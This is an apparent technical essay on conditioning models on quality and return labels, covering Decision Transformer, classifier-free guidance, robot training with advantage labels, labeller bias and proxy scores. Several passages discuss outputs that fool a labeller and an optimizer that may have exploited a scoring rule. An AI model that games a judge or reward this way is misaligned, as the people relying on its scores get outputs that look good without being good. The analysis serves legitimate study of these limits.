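In an experiment with molecules, a model fell short when asked for combinations of properties that had few examples in its training data. Peysakhovich and Berman (2026), in *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, trained a small language model to write chemical formulas from lists of properties. When they gave it the properties of real molecules it had not seen, its formulas matched more than 95% of those properties. They also wrote 24 scoring rules, worked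 out which properties would score best under each, and asked the model for them. On a scale where 0 is the model's score without a request and 1 is the score of the ideal combination, its formulas averaged 0.73.

One rule rewarded molecules that resemble drugs but do not dissolve easily in fat. Asking for the ideal combination scored −0.14, worse than making no request. Under four of the rules, including this one, asking directly did worse than both of the other methods the researchers tried. They explain that these rules reward a high value of one property and a low value of another, but the two usually rise together, so the training data contain few such molecules.

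### Asking for a score

Reinforcement learning is a good place to test such requests, because many of its tasks have numerical scores. In *return-conditioned learning*, a model trains on recorded attempts at a task, each labelled with its *return*, the total reward it earned. The user then asks the model for a high return.

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) did this with the same kind of network that language models use. For each step of an attempt, the training sequence lists the reward still to come, the current situation and the action taken, and the model learns to predict the action. At test time, the user sets a target reward, such as 10 points, and a program subtracts each reward the model earns, so after the model has earned 3 points the target is 7.

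Asking for success can make a model reliable at something that only a few of its training examples achieved. In one task, the model had to pick up a key in the first room, cross an empty room and reach a door in the third, with no reward until the end. Random actions succeeded 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 random attempts, the model succeeded 94.6% of the time when asked for success. That is about a 30-fold gain, close to the 1/q limit of 32 for a label on 3.1% of the data.

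Filtering did equally well. A model trained only on the successful attempts reached 95.1%. On eight data sets of simulated robot control, imitating the best tenth of the data gave an average score of 56.7, against 56.1 for Decision Transformer. Labels were more useful when data were scarce. With only 1% of the available recordings of four Atari video games, imitating the best tenth did worse than Decision Transformer in every game. In Breakout, it scored 28.5 against Decision Transformer's 267.5, on a scale where 100 is the level of a professional player.

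Chen and colleagues also asked for returns above the highest in the data. In some games, such as Seaquest, they found that the model could sometimes extrapolate. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), however, reports that performance followed the requested return up to a point near the best in the data, then dropped sharply when the user asked for more. The paper attributes this unreliability to both the quality of the data and the design of the model.

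### When a high score means good luck

Even a return that is common in the data can be the wrong thing to ask for. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, wrote out what the model learns, using Bayes' rule:

p(action | situation, return) = p(action | situation) × p(return | situation, action) / p(return | situation)

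The model favours actions that often came before the requested return. These need not be the actions with the highest average return.

Suppose a model is trained on 500 plays of a safe option that always pays $90 and 500 plays of a gamble that pays $100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. About 50 plays earned $100, and all of them were gambles. When asked for $100, the model will therefore always gamble, earning $10 on average instead of $90.

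Asking for $90 solves the problem in this case, but sometimes no request does. Suppose every play either wins or loses, and a good action wins 90% of the time while a bad one wins 10%. The people who made the recordings chose the good action in only 100 of 1,000 plays. Each action therefore produced 90 wins, so a model asked for a win will choose each one half the time and win 50% of its plays. That is much better than the 18% in the data, but always choosing the good action would win 90%.

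Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that return-conditioned learning works under three conditions. The requested return must occur often enough in the data from every starting point, actions must have nearly predictable results, and the target must fall by exactly the reward earned at each step. If the return occurs with probability at least α, an action has an unexpected result with probability at most ε, and the task has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, then

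requested return − average return achieved ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

When results are perfectly predictable, ε is zero and the model achieves what the user requests. Otherwise, the guarantee is weaker for rarer requests. If ε is 0.001 and α is 0.01, the possible shortfall is 0.10 for a one-step task. For a ten-step task it is 10.2, more than the total reward available, so the formula guarantees nothing.

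*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studies the same problem in Connect Four. The opponent plays perfectly except for a small chance of failing to block the rightmost column. The model can win by playing perfectly to the end, or by stacking four pieces on the right if the opponent fails to block them. The recorded games mark this lucky win the same as any other, and it comes quickly.

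Labels on text can also reward luck when they record a single result. A faulty program may pass a weak set of tests, and a student may guess the right answer. Shypula and colleagues removed such luck from their speed labels by using a simulated processor. When the task itself makes results vary, the label has to be based on an estimate of how well an action works on average.

### Joining good parts and cancelling errors

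A model can sometimes produce outputs better than its training examples, even when given a request it saw in training. The methods for this start with plain conditioning. They become optimization when they add a step that shifts probability further towards the outputs that rank highest by some measure.

A model could improve on its training examples by joining the good parts of different ones. Suppose one worker assembles boxes well from flat sheets but sticks the labels on crooked, while another starts with assembled boxes and labels them perfectly. A robot could learn the whole job by copying the assembly from the first worker and the labeling from the second. But no recording that starts with a flat sheet earns a full score, so asking for a full score at the start is a request that never appeared in training.

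Researchers call this joining *stitching*. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which standard return-conditioned learning fails to stitch even with unlimited data, because each label describes a whole attempt. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists stitching as the central limitation of Decision Transformers. The amount of data needed can also grow quickly with the length of the task. In another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, where every action has a predictable result, a task of H steps requires on the order of 10^(H/2) recorded attempts (ten billion for 20 steps) before any request makes the model choose better than the people or programs it learned from.

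Another test used a simulated object moving on a plane. The training data came from a random walk, the goal at the centre gave a reward, and a ring around the goal gave a penalty. Most walks that reached the goal spent longer in the ring than at the goal, so almost none had a positive total reward. The return-conditioned models never learned to earn a positive total. They did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal, but a method that estimated the value of each situation did better.

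A partial solution is to ask at every point for the highest return seen from there. In the box example, the robot would first aim for a well-assembled box and then, with the box in front of it, for a perfect label. Chen and colleagues used this approach to find shortest paths through a small network after training only on random walks. This is already a simple form of optimization, and it can still favor actions that led to high returns only by luck.

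Models can also combine skills without such a procedure. π0.7 folded T-shirts on a type of robot for which its training data had no laundry recordings. The data did include other robots folding laundry and that type of robot doing other tasks.

A model can also outperform its training examples by cancelling out their errors. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They proved that low-temperature sampling can make this possible, and tested the explanation in experiments.

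Suppose that in a typical position 40% of players find the best move, while 10% choose each of six worse moves. A model that imitates them perfectly finds the best move 40% of the time. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the model plays the best move 73% of the time, and at 0.2, 99% of the time. Lowering the temperature helps here because the players make different mistakes, so the best move is the most common one even though most players miss it.

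This selects far more strongly than a label on whole games could. If the same odds applied to 40 moves in a row, an ordinary player would find all 40 about once in eight quadrillion games. No collection would contain such a game to label, but the model can play it by choosing the most common move each time.

The method fails when players share a mistake. If 55% fall into the same trap, a model at low temperature will fall into it almost every time. Low-temperature sampling also cannot find a strong move that few players consider, so it does little for writing or research in which the best idea is unusual. Any temperature below 1 is already optimization, but it optimizes the model's own probability rather than quality.

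### Guidance

*Guidance* strengthens the effect of a label by comparing the model's predictions with and without it. For a label c and a weight w, the guided distribution is

log p_w(x) = log p(x) + w × [log p(x | c) − log p(x)] − log Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A weight of 0 gives the base distribution and a weight of 1 gives plain conditioning. A higher weight exaggerates the difference that the label makes. By Bayes' rule, this is the same as

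p_w(x) = p(x) × p(c | x)^w / Z′

where p(c | x) is the chance that output x would receive the label, and Z′ is another scaling constant. A weight of 3 therefore has the same effect as requiring three independent labellers to agree, each with the same chance of awarding the label.

The table applies the formula to an invented model. It includes a rare kind of output that fools the labeller.

| Kind of output | Chance of a "high" label | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 10 | w = 50 |
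|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 89.99% | 62.5% | 4.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Good | 50% | 9% | 31.2% | 57.6% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Excellent | 90% | 1% | 6.2% | 37.3% | 94.9% | 35.1% |
| Fools the labeller | 99.9% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 64.9% |

Plain conditioning makes excellent outputs about six times as common. The label covers 14.4% of the data, so by the 1/q limit no output can become more than 6.9 times as likely. Guidance becomes optimization once its weight exceeds 1, and a weight of 10 goes far beyond this limit and makes excellent work typical. But Taylor's bound on hidden costs depended on the same limit, so it no longer applies. At a weight of 50, outputs that fool the labeller are about 6,500 times as common as before and make up most of what the model produces.

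*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called CFGRL and proves a condition under which guidance helps. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an action's *advantage* is how much better it does on average than the policy's usual choice in the same situation. If the chance of the label never falls as the advantage rises, the guided policy earns at least as much reward on average as the base policy, for any guidance weight of 0 or more.

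The proof first considers using guidance for one decision and then returning to the old policy. Guidance gives more weight to actions with a higher advantage, so the average value of the chosen action cannot fall, whatever the situation. A standard theorem extends this result to using guidance for every decision. Because the advantage is an average, a correct advantage label also avoids the error in the gambling example. The average play there earns $50, so the safe option has an advantage of +$40 and the gamble has −$40.

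Frans and colleagues also connect guidance to preference training. If the probability of the label is proportional to the exponential of the advantage, the guided policy has the same form as the solution to reward maximisation with a KL penalty, where the guidance weight w equals 1/β and β is the strength of the penalty. Raising the weight at test time therefore has the same effect as training with a weaker penalty.

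They tested guidance on simulated tasks in which the label was a goal to reach. In a giant maze, success rose from 4% with plain conditioning to 30% with a weight of 3. In one cube-moving task it rose from 13% to 37%, but in another cube task it fell from 10% to 7%, and on the hardest puzzle it stayed at zero. Success generally improved as the weight increased, but sometimes declined past a certain point, probably because the actions had moved too far from the data.

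The theorem assumes exact advantages and sampling, which real models don't have. If the label depends only on whether the advantage is positive, p(c | x) is 0 or 1, so increasing the weight, which raises it to a higher power, should change nothing. In practice, changing the weight still affected the results. The theorem also compares the guided policy only with the base policy, so it doesn't show that each increase in the weight will help.

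Tasks vary widely in how much guidance they can take before performance drops. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control*, adapted the method to ordinary reinforcement learning. In two simple tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, performance kept improving up to a weight of 20. In more complex tasks, such as controlling a simulated humanoid, it had dropped sharply by the time the weight reached 1.3.

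On real robots, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) found in *π*0.6* that high guidance weights can push actions to the edge of what the model has learned, making movements overly aggressive. They used weights between 1.5 and 2.5 where guidance helped. For π0.7, Ai and colleagues used weights of 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2.

Guidance can also replace a direct request for a combination of properties that is rare in the training data. Peysakhovich and Berman took up to 64 property lists from real molecules, then steered each token towards the lists that scored well and away from those that scored badly. On the rule for drug-like molecules that do not dissolve easily in fat, this scored 0.59, compared with −0.14 for the direct request. Across all 24 rules, however, guidance averaged 0.56 and direct requests averaged 0.73. Reinforcement learning averaged 0.76, partly because under a few rules it found molecules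 that scored far above 1 and were very unlike the training data. The researchers could not say whether these molecules were real improvements or exploited the scoring rule.

### Learning from new attempts

A model can also produce new examples and learn from the better ones. π*0.6, a robot model from Physical Intelligence, does this with a method called RECAP. The robot attempts a task, people record whether it succeeded, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. A second network, the *value model*, learns to predict how many more steps the robot needs to finish. It then labels the actions, and the robot model trains on all the data with these labels. The cycle can then repeat.

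The labels depend on the advantage of each action. Suppose the value model predicts that the robot needs 1,000 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 900. The estimate fell by 100 in 50 steps, so the advantage is +50. If the advantage is above a threshold, the training text includes "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". Amin and colleagues set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's attempts counted as positive in most tasks. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, only about 10% did. They always labelled human corrections as positive.

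This reduces the effect of luck because the value model estimates how a situation usually turns out, but an accident within the 50 steps still affects the label. In pretraining, the researchers used the actual result of the whole recording, which leaves more room for chance.

Repeated rounds of labeling and training can select for good actions more strongly than a single round. A label on 40% of the data can make an action at most 2.5 times as likely. If the model learned perfectly and each round started from the previous round's distribution, five rounds could raise that limit to about 98 times. RECAP probably compounds more slowly, because each round also trains on the older data and restarts from the pretrained model.

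Amin and colleagues compared the final models with versions that had learned the tasks only from demonstrations. On making espresso and folding varied laundry, the final models had more than twice as many successes per hour and roughly half the failure rate. Their success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry.

For the T-shirts and shorts task, the robot made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, without human corrections. The success rate passed 90% after the first round. The second round mainly increased speed, and successes per hour rose by 50% over the two rounds. For box assembly, each round used 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with human corrections. Successes per hour fell after the first round but were double the starting level after the second. In a separate test, the researchers targeted a single fault, folding a shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds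 of 600 attempts, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

Training with labels also worked better than two other methods on the same data. Amin and colleagues used the same laundry recordings to train models with advantage-weighted regression, which gives better actions more weight, and with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Both models had far fewer successes per hour than the one trained with labels. PPO normally learns from fresh attempts by the current model, so a fixed set of recordings put it at a disadvantage.

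Training once on these labels is still conditional training. It becomes optimization when the improved model makes new attempts and the value model's ratings of them are used to train the next version. Amin and colleagues call the whole method reinforcement learning, and it has the same structure as the loop that *Quark* uses for text.

The method still depends on people to judge success, correct mistakes and reset the scene. It also explores very little, relying on random variation in the robot's actions and on human corrections to find new solutions. A much better way of folding a shirt could therefore go undiscovered if it differs greatly from anything the robot or its operators try.

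## What selection the labels contain

RECAP uses people and a value model to determine which of a robot's actions were good. Every quality label depends on a similar judgment, because next-token training does not itself favor one label over another.

Suppose developers use two new tokens to label documents as "high" or "low" quality, and a bug swaps them on every document. Training would go just as well, and the model would be just as capable, but a user who asked for "high" would get low-quality text. The preference for good text has to come from outside the model, partly from the labeller, partly from whoever produced the good examples, and partly from the designers who chose what to measure and which label to request.

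### Judging before training instead of after sampling

Best-of-n sampling and conditional training can use the same judge at different times. In best-of-n, the judge reads n new documents for every request. In conditional training, it reads the training documents in advance, and the model learns the result:

p(x | L) = p(x) × P(L | x) / P(L)

The only term that separates good documents from bad ones is P(L | x), the chance that the labeller gives document x the label.

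Cui and colleagues labelled about 16.4 billion tokens of mathematics and code in their general mix, or about 16 million documents if each has 1,000 tokens. A judge that picks the best of 100 documents of that length for every request would have read as much after 164,000 requests. A popular model receives far more requests than that, so judging in advance can greatly reduce the judge's work.

The model still contributes something, because the training documents may not answer a particular user's question, and the model then has to work out what a highly graded answer would look like. But in doing so it extends the labeller's preferences, including any mistaken ones, to a new case.

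### The cost of labelling

Cui and colleagues' formula, with six operations per parameter for a training token and two for a token the judge processes, gives the following for their 7.5-billion-parameter model and 106 billion training tokens:

training: 6 × 7.5 billion × 106 billion ≈ 4.8 × 10²¹ operations

The labelled documents made up about 15% of the original collection. (They supplied 22% of the training tokens because the model saw the mathematics about twice, but the judge had to read each document only once.) The judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for any one token. The labelling cost therefore depends on which number goes into the formula:

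all parameters: 2 × 30 billion × 16.4 billion ≈ 9.8 × 10²⁰ operations, or 21% of training

active parameters: 2 × 3 billion × 16.4 billion ≈ 9.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 2% of training

The paper refers only to the judge's "size", without specifying which count it means. It describes labelling as using a small fraction of the training compute, which fits 2% better than 21%. The active count is also closer to the arithmetic the judge performs.

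Both percentages are lower limits because they leave out the tokens the judge generates. For each document, it generates reasoning, then a score and an explanation for each of five qualities and for the document overall. If it generates one token for every two it reads, the percentages rise to about 31% and 3%. Labelling all 106 billion tokens would take at least 133% of the compute used for training by the first count and 13% by the second.

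This extra compute is small compared with the reported benefit. Cui and colleagues found that labels could make training up to 2.8 times as compute-efficient, after counting the compute used for labelling. Developers can also reuse the labels for later models. But the formula leaves out the compute used to train the judge, even though the labels pass on the judge's knowledge of good mathematics and code.

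### What labellers reward

Classifiers for offensive language can wrongly treat a dialect as offensive. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap and colleagues (2019) found that features of African American English correlated with higher toxicity ratings in several widely used collections of tweets rated by people. Classifiers trained on these ratings were up to twice as likely to flag tweets as offensive if they were in that dialect or by self-identified African Americans. Raters flagged fewer of these tweets when the researchers drew their attention to the dialect.

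*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al., 2021) examined how the bias affects generated text. It found that common methods of steering models away from toxicity made them worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minority groups, because the methods had picked up accidental associations in the toxicity data.

A quality label can pass on the same bias. Suppose a tenth of a collection is in a dialect that is no more offensive than the rest, but the labeller marks 5% of the dialect's sentences "good", compared with 10% of the others. The dialect then makes up 5.3% of the "good" text, so conditioning on the label roughly halves its share. Guidance with a weight of 3 reduces the share to 1.4%.

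Classifiers for text quality have a similar problem. Developers often train them to recognise text that resembles Wikipedia, books or news, then use them to select web pages. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) applied the kind of filter used for GPT-3 to articles from American high school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not correspond to factual accuracy or literary acclaim.

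A language-model judge can follow written criteria, but it too can give high scores to text that only looks good. Cui and colleagues print a document from their mathematics collection in which a fraction to be simplified has no denominator. The word "denominator" fills the gap, and the stated conclusion is that the answer depends on what the denominator is. The judge gave this document 5 out of 5 for both educational value and accuracy, and 4 overall. It gave a correct geometry worksheet only 3 overall, partly because the facts were common knowledge and the style was plain.

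The criteria suit code even less well. Cui and colleagues had Claude, an Anthropic model, write critiques typical of each grade in the training data. One grade 2 critique describes a strong implementation that loses marks because it is working code rather than an educational document. A model that learns from such grades will associate some good programs with low quality.

Language-model judges have other biases as well. *DesignTaste* (2026) cites work by Zheng and colleagues (2023) on judges that respond to the order of the answers, their length, and whether the judge wrote them. Cui and colleagues randomised the order when they compared documents in pairs, but this does not address the other two biases. A preference for a model's own style could matter a great deal when language models produce both the labels and the examples.

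### Who produced the good examples

A label can only select from what is already in the training data, and some of that data may come from an already optimized system. For example, the training data for the robot model π0.7 include recordings of π*0.6 during reinforcement learning. Ai and colleagues describe this as a kind of "distillation", in which the general model inherits the abilities of specialists.

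Several rounds of selection take place before a user asks π0.7 for quality 5 and a fast run. The value model identified π*0.6's better actions, training made those actions more common, and people graded the resulting recordings.

The specialists could dominate the top label even if they made a minority of the recordings. Suppose a task has 10,000 recordings, 2,000 of them by specialists. Half of the specialists' recordings are fast and earn the top grade, compared with 5% of the others. The specialists then supply 1,000 of the 1,400 recordings that match the user's request, and so most of what the model is being asked to imitate.

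The 1/q limit leaves out this earlier selection because it measures improvement over the training data, not over an untrained system. Suppose a robot folds a shirt perfectly once in 1,000 attempts before reinforcement learning, and developers add enough specialist recordings that one recording in ten shows a perfect fold. A perfect label on that tenth makes perfect folds ten times as common as in the recordings. The overall improvement is 1,000-fold, so the specialists account for the other factor of 100, or 4.6 of the 6.9 nats of selection, and the label accounts for 2.3.

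The experiments do not show how much the specialists contributed to π0.7. Removing all recordings of earlier models made the robot worse on every task tested, but those recordings included failures and ordinary test runs as well as the specialists' work.

π0.7 also did things its specialists had not. It sometimes outperformed them, which Ai and colleagues attribute to the wider range of situations in the weaker recordings. When it folded T-shirts on a type of robot that had no laundry recordings, it matched expert operators making their first attempts on that robot. The researchers kept robot-generated recordings from their tests of generalisation out of the training data, so the model was not repeating earlier successes on those tests.

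In other experiments, the producers had almost no skill. The recordings for the task with a key and three rooms came from random actions, so the success label was the only source of selection. The model's 94.6% success rate is therefore better evidence for the effect of conditioning itself than a similar result from expert recordings would be, though the task was far simpler than folding laundry.

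### The designers' choices

Designers decide what counts as quality before any labeller assigns a grade. Yan and colleagues compared two definitions on the same robot demonstrations. The first gave 80% of the weight to the object's progress towards its goal and 20% to how close the robot's hand was to the object. Under this definition, a robot reaching purposefully for a cup can score much like one that hesitates, because the cup isn't moving in either case. The second definition gave separate scores for approaching the object and handling it.

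The researchers then trained two of the models on the better half of the data under each definition and compared the results with training on a random half. When they scored short stretches under the first definition, selection raised SmolVLA's success rate by 3.2 percentage points but lowered X-VLA's by 3.0. Selection under the second definition raised both rates, by 3.1 and 2.6 points respectively.

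The better definition agreed less with people's judgements. On the 50 demonstrations that people judged, the first definition had a correlation of 0.61 with their judgements and the second had 0.53. Yet when the researchers compared 36 combinations of model, definition, label length and training method, they found that labels based on the second definition gave a consistent improvement when applied to whole demonstrations.

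Cui and colleagues also gave more weight to mathematics and code, where they expected labels to be most informative, and cut ordinary web pages from 21% of the training mix to 7.5%. The unlabelled model trained on the same mix, so the comparison is fair, but it shows how labels perform on data designed to suit them.

For one fine-tuning collection, the researchers switched from grading documents separately to comparing them in pairs. They also changed the judge's instructions, telling it to check whether the final answer was correct and to favor correct solutions to harder problems. Some of the 0.7-point gain may therefore have come from better criteria rather than from the pairwise comparisons.

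Cui and colleagues chose the label after seeing the test scores, which adds further selection. If five labels work equally well and each measured score has independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the best score will be 1.2 points too high on average. With 50 critiques, it will be 2.2 points too high. Real scores on the same test share some of their error, which makes the effect smaller. A user with a new task has no test scores, so they cannot choose the best label this way.

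The researchers set some thresholds without this kind of search. When they converted the pairwise comparisons into labels, they labeled the top 15% of documents "high" and did not adjust the cutoff to improve test results. That makes the gain easier to trust, but with a 15% cutoff, excellent documents can be at most 6.7 times as common among those labeled "high" as among all documents.

### When the score is a proxy

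A score is a *proxy* when it measures something that tends to accompany merit rather than merit itself. In mild cases, using a proxy only slows improvement. If score and merit follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.53, the figure for one of Yan and colleagues' definitions, then examples labeled as the top 1% by score average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in score but only 1.4 in merit. For the top 0.1%, the averages are 3.4 and 1.8.

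A rarer label can also make things worse when the highest scores come mostly from something other than merit. Suppose a collection of 10 million documents contains 1,000 excellent ones and 10,000 that are polished and sound expert but say nothing useful. The labeller rates both kinds above ordinary documents, but gives its highest scores to the most polished.

| Documents with the label | Excellent | Polished but empty | Ordinary | Precision |
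|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 900 | 9,000 | 90,100 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 800 | 8,500 | 700 | 8.0% |
| 5,000 | 150 | 4,840 | 10 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 995 | 0 | 0.5% |

At first, a stricter threshold improves precision because it removes ordinary documents. Between the second and third rows, however, it removes 5,000 documents, of which 650 (13%) are excellent. Only 8% of the whole labelled group is excellent, so the remaining group gets worse. In general, raising a threshold improves precision only if the documents it removes are less often excellent than the group as a whole.

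The last label in the table applies 9.2 nats of selection pressure, twice as much as the first, but produces fewer excellent documents. Judged only by the labeller's scores, the documents would seem to improve steadily.

The code results in Introspective Training fit this pattern, since the rare "high" label did worse than the middle ones. But the model also trained on fewer examples with that label, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

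In research proposals, good presentation does not always indicate merit. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares proposals written by six language models with papers that researchers published in 2026. Experts who did not know which were which rated the models' proposals below the human papers. The gap was smallest for presentation and largest for expected success, so a labeller that relied heavily on presentation would overrate the models' proposals.

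Rarity is not a reliable sign of quality either. The proposals whose ideas appeared in none of the human papers did worst in the expert review, which suggests that they were weaker ideas rather than opportunities people had missed. The tail of a distribution contains many outputs that are rare because they are bad, along with the excellent ones.

### What a labeller cannot recognise

Conditioning on a label cannot separate two kinds of document that the labeller scores alike. Suppose the labeller in the table gave excellent and polished documents the same range of scores. A threshold strict enough to exclude every ordinary document would still keep ten polished documents for every excellent one, a precision of 9%.

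Conditioning on a label L multiplies the probability of each document x by P(L | x) / P(L). If an excellent document and a polished one have the same chance of getting the label, their probabilities rise by the same factor and the ratio between them stays at one to ten. Guidance raises this factor to a higher power, but it is still the same for both. Best-of-n sampling with the same judge has the same limit, because the judge scores both alike. In the extreme case, where the labeller scores excellent documents exactly like ordinary ones, conditioning on the label doesn't change the probability of an excellent output.

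Additional rounds of labelling don't help unless they add new information, such as a test result or a rating from a second judge that misses different flaws. The model may still improve for reasons other than the label's selection, such as learning more from its training data or cancelling out individual mistakes at low temperature.

A labeller can detect excellent work without understanding what makes it excellent, as long as the labels depend on something that reliably differs between excellent work and the rest. Shypula and colleagues timed programs on a simulated processor, and the timings identified the programs that used clever algorithms, even though the simulator could not recognise such algorithms.

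### Whether judging is easier than producing

One reply is that recognising good work is often much easier than producing it. Most people who enjoy a great novel could not write one, and a program can check a completed sudoku instantly. If the same holds for language models, a model that writes mediocre prose could still be a good labeller, and a model trained on its labels could learn to write better than the labeller.

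The argument works best when someone can check the result. Tests can show that a program fails, and a timer can show that it is slow. Someone labelling existing work can also wait to see how a robot's attempt or an experiment turned out, which a judge choosing between new outputs usually cannot do.

Judging work in hindsight still requires a good measure of success. *TastyBench* measures the quality of a research project by its paper's citation rate, meaning how quickly the paper gains citations. The language models it tested predicted this rate poorly, but the researchers suspect that citations are a flawed proxy for research quality.

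Even experts can find work hard to judge without a reliable check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models could judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them. Each researcher scored proposals alone, discussed disagreements with a partner and then revised the scores.

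Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of pairs, barely more than by chance. If every pair had a correct answer and the researchers made independent mistakes, each would have been right about 62% of the time, not 53%. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only judgements that a researcher was strongly confident in after discussion.

For the final test, they also required a clear difference between the two scores, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that an experienced researcher would match the chosen answers 77% of the time. In their August 2026 results, the best language model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60%, and the worst matched 41%. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

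Some of the failures occurred because the models put too much weight on how well each proposal answered its research question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Changing the order of the two proposals also shifted the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

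More effort may help. Fable 5 rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest, although most of the other models did not improve with more reasoning. A commenter on the forum post for *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the commenter noted that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web.

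A judge that does somewhat better than chance is of limited use for finding rare excellent documents. Suppose the judge's scores for excellent and ordinary documents follow two bell curves of equal width. Its accuracy at choosing the excellent document from a pair determines how far apart the curves are, and therefore how well a label based on its scores can separate excellent documents from ordinary ones.

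| Accuracy on pairs | Gain from a label on the top 1% | Gain from a label on the top 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | none |
| 60% | 2.5-fold | 3.9-fold |
| 77% | 10-fold | 37-fold |
| 95% | 50-fold | 790-fold |

If one document in 10,000 is excellent, the rarer label has a precision of only 8% with the 95%-accurate judge and 0.04% with the 60%-accurate judge. The accuracies from *TASTE* don't translate directly into these figures, because its pairs consist of a better and a worse model-written proposal rather than an excellent and an ordinary one. But the calculation shows that a judge can usually choose the better of two documents and still give a rare label mostly to documents that aren't excellent.

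Judging several times can raise accuracy if the mistakes are independent. If a judge is right 60% of the time, the majority of seven independent judgements is right 71% of the time. However, repeated judgements by one model are rarely independent, and more votes do not remove a shared bias towards polished writing.

In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), models were better at producing good work than at picking it out. Kanke gave six models seven recent papers on language technology and had them propose small follow-up experiments, five at a time. The models predicted whether each experiment would reach a threshold they had set, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. A separate model then tried to run every experiment, and three language models assessed the results.

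The assessors judged 194 of the 415 proposed experiments to be sound, valuable and new. A model's first choice was the most valuable of its five experiments more often than a random choice would have been. But Kanke found no evidence that this choice was better than the experiment the model had written first. The models' predictions were not clearly more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the model that saw only the paper and the five plans.

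The assessors in this study were also language models, so their judgments of value may have their own biases. Kanke cites work by Ho and colleagues showing that models asked whether research proposals are sound tend strongly to approve them. A labeller with that tendency would give its top grade to so many documents that the label would not be very selective.

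## Whether conditioning can take the place of strong optimization

A labeller that approves too much can still help a user who wants tidy code or a decent essay. A proof of a famous open problem needs far more selection. *Strong optimization* here means any procedure that makes extremely improbable outputs typical, whether by search, grading or repeated training. The argument that conditioning cannot replace it runs as follows:

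1. Some valuable outputs, such as a major scientific result, are extremely improbable under any distribution of existing text.
2. Exact conditioning on a label that covers a fraction q of the data makes an output at most 1/q times as likely.
3. A model learns a label only from the examples that carry it.
4. If such an output becomes typical, strong optimization must therefore have entered somewhere else: in the labels, the training data, guidance or repeated rounds of training.

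Suppose a model trained on ten billion documents would write a certain proof once in 10^30 attempts. A label on just one of those documents could make the proof at most ten billion times as likely, which is still only once in 10^20 attempts. If the model needs 1,000 examples to learn the label, the label can make the proof at most ten million times as likely.

### Hard work as a series of ordinary steps

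An improbable result may consist of steps that are each probable. A model that gets each step of a 1,000-step proof right half the time completes the whole proof about once in 10^301 attempts. If it instead gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it completes the proof in 37% of attempts, although each step is less than twice as likely to be right as before. Conditioning on a label that applies to half of all steps could achieve this if the label were accurate enough.

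Such a label is hard to get. A valid step may not help prove the theorem, so the labeller has to know which steps belong to a successful proof. This is easy for published proofs, because mathematicians have already done the searching and left out their failed attempts, but no such record exists for an open problem.

A program that checks each step as the model writes it would also help. The model could retry each step until it was right, which would take about 2,000 attempts in total instead of 10^301. But retrying is itself strong optimization by repetition, applied a little at each step.

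Some proofs may also need one highly unusual step. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the necessary idea on each attempt, finding it takes about a million attempts. In Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao says people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields.

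### Long requests and labels that generalise

A user's request, like a label, selects among the model's possible outputs, and it can be much rarer than any label. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) describes a prompted language model as a quantilizer whose q is the chance that a person would write that prompt. If each word of a 50-word prompt had a one-in-20 chance, q would be about one in 10^65. The exact prompt doesn't need to appear in the training data, because the model has learned the words from other texts.

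Nearly all of that selection goes into the topic and wording, so this is not the exception to the argument that it seems to be. Stating in the prompt that a correct proof follows helps little, for the same reason that flattery does, and the model may respond with fiction. A correct proof becomes much more likely only if the prompt contains information correlated with correctness, such as the first half of the proof, and someone has to find that information first.

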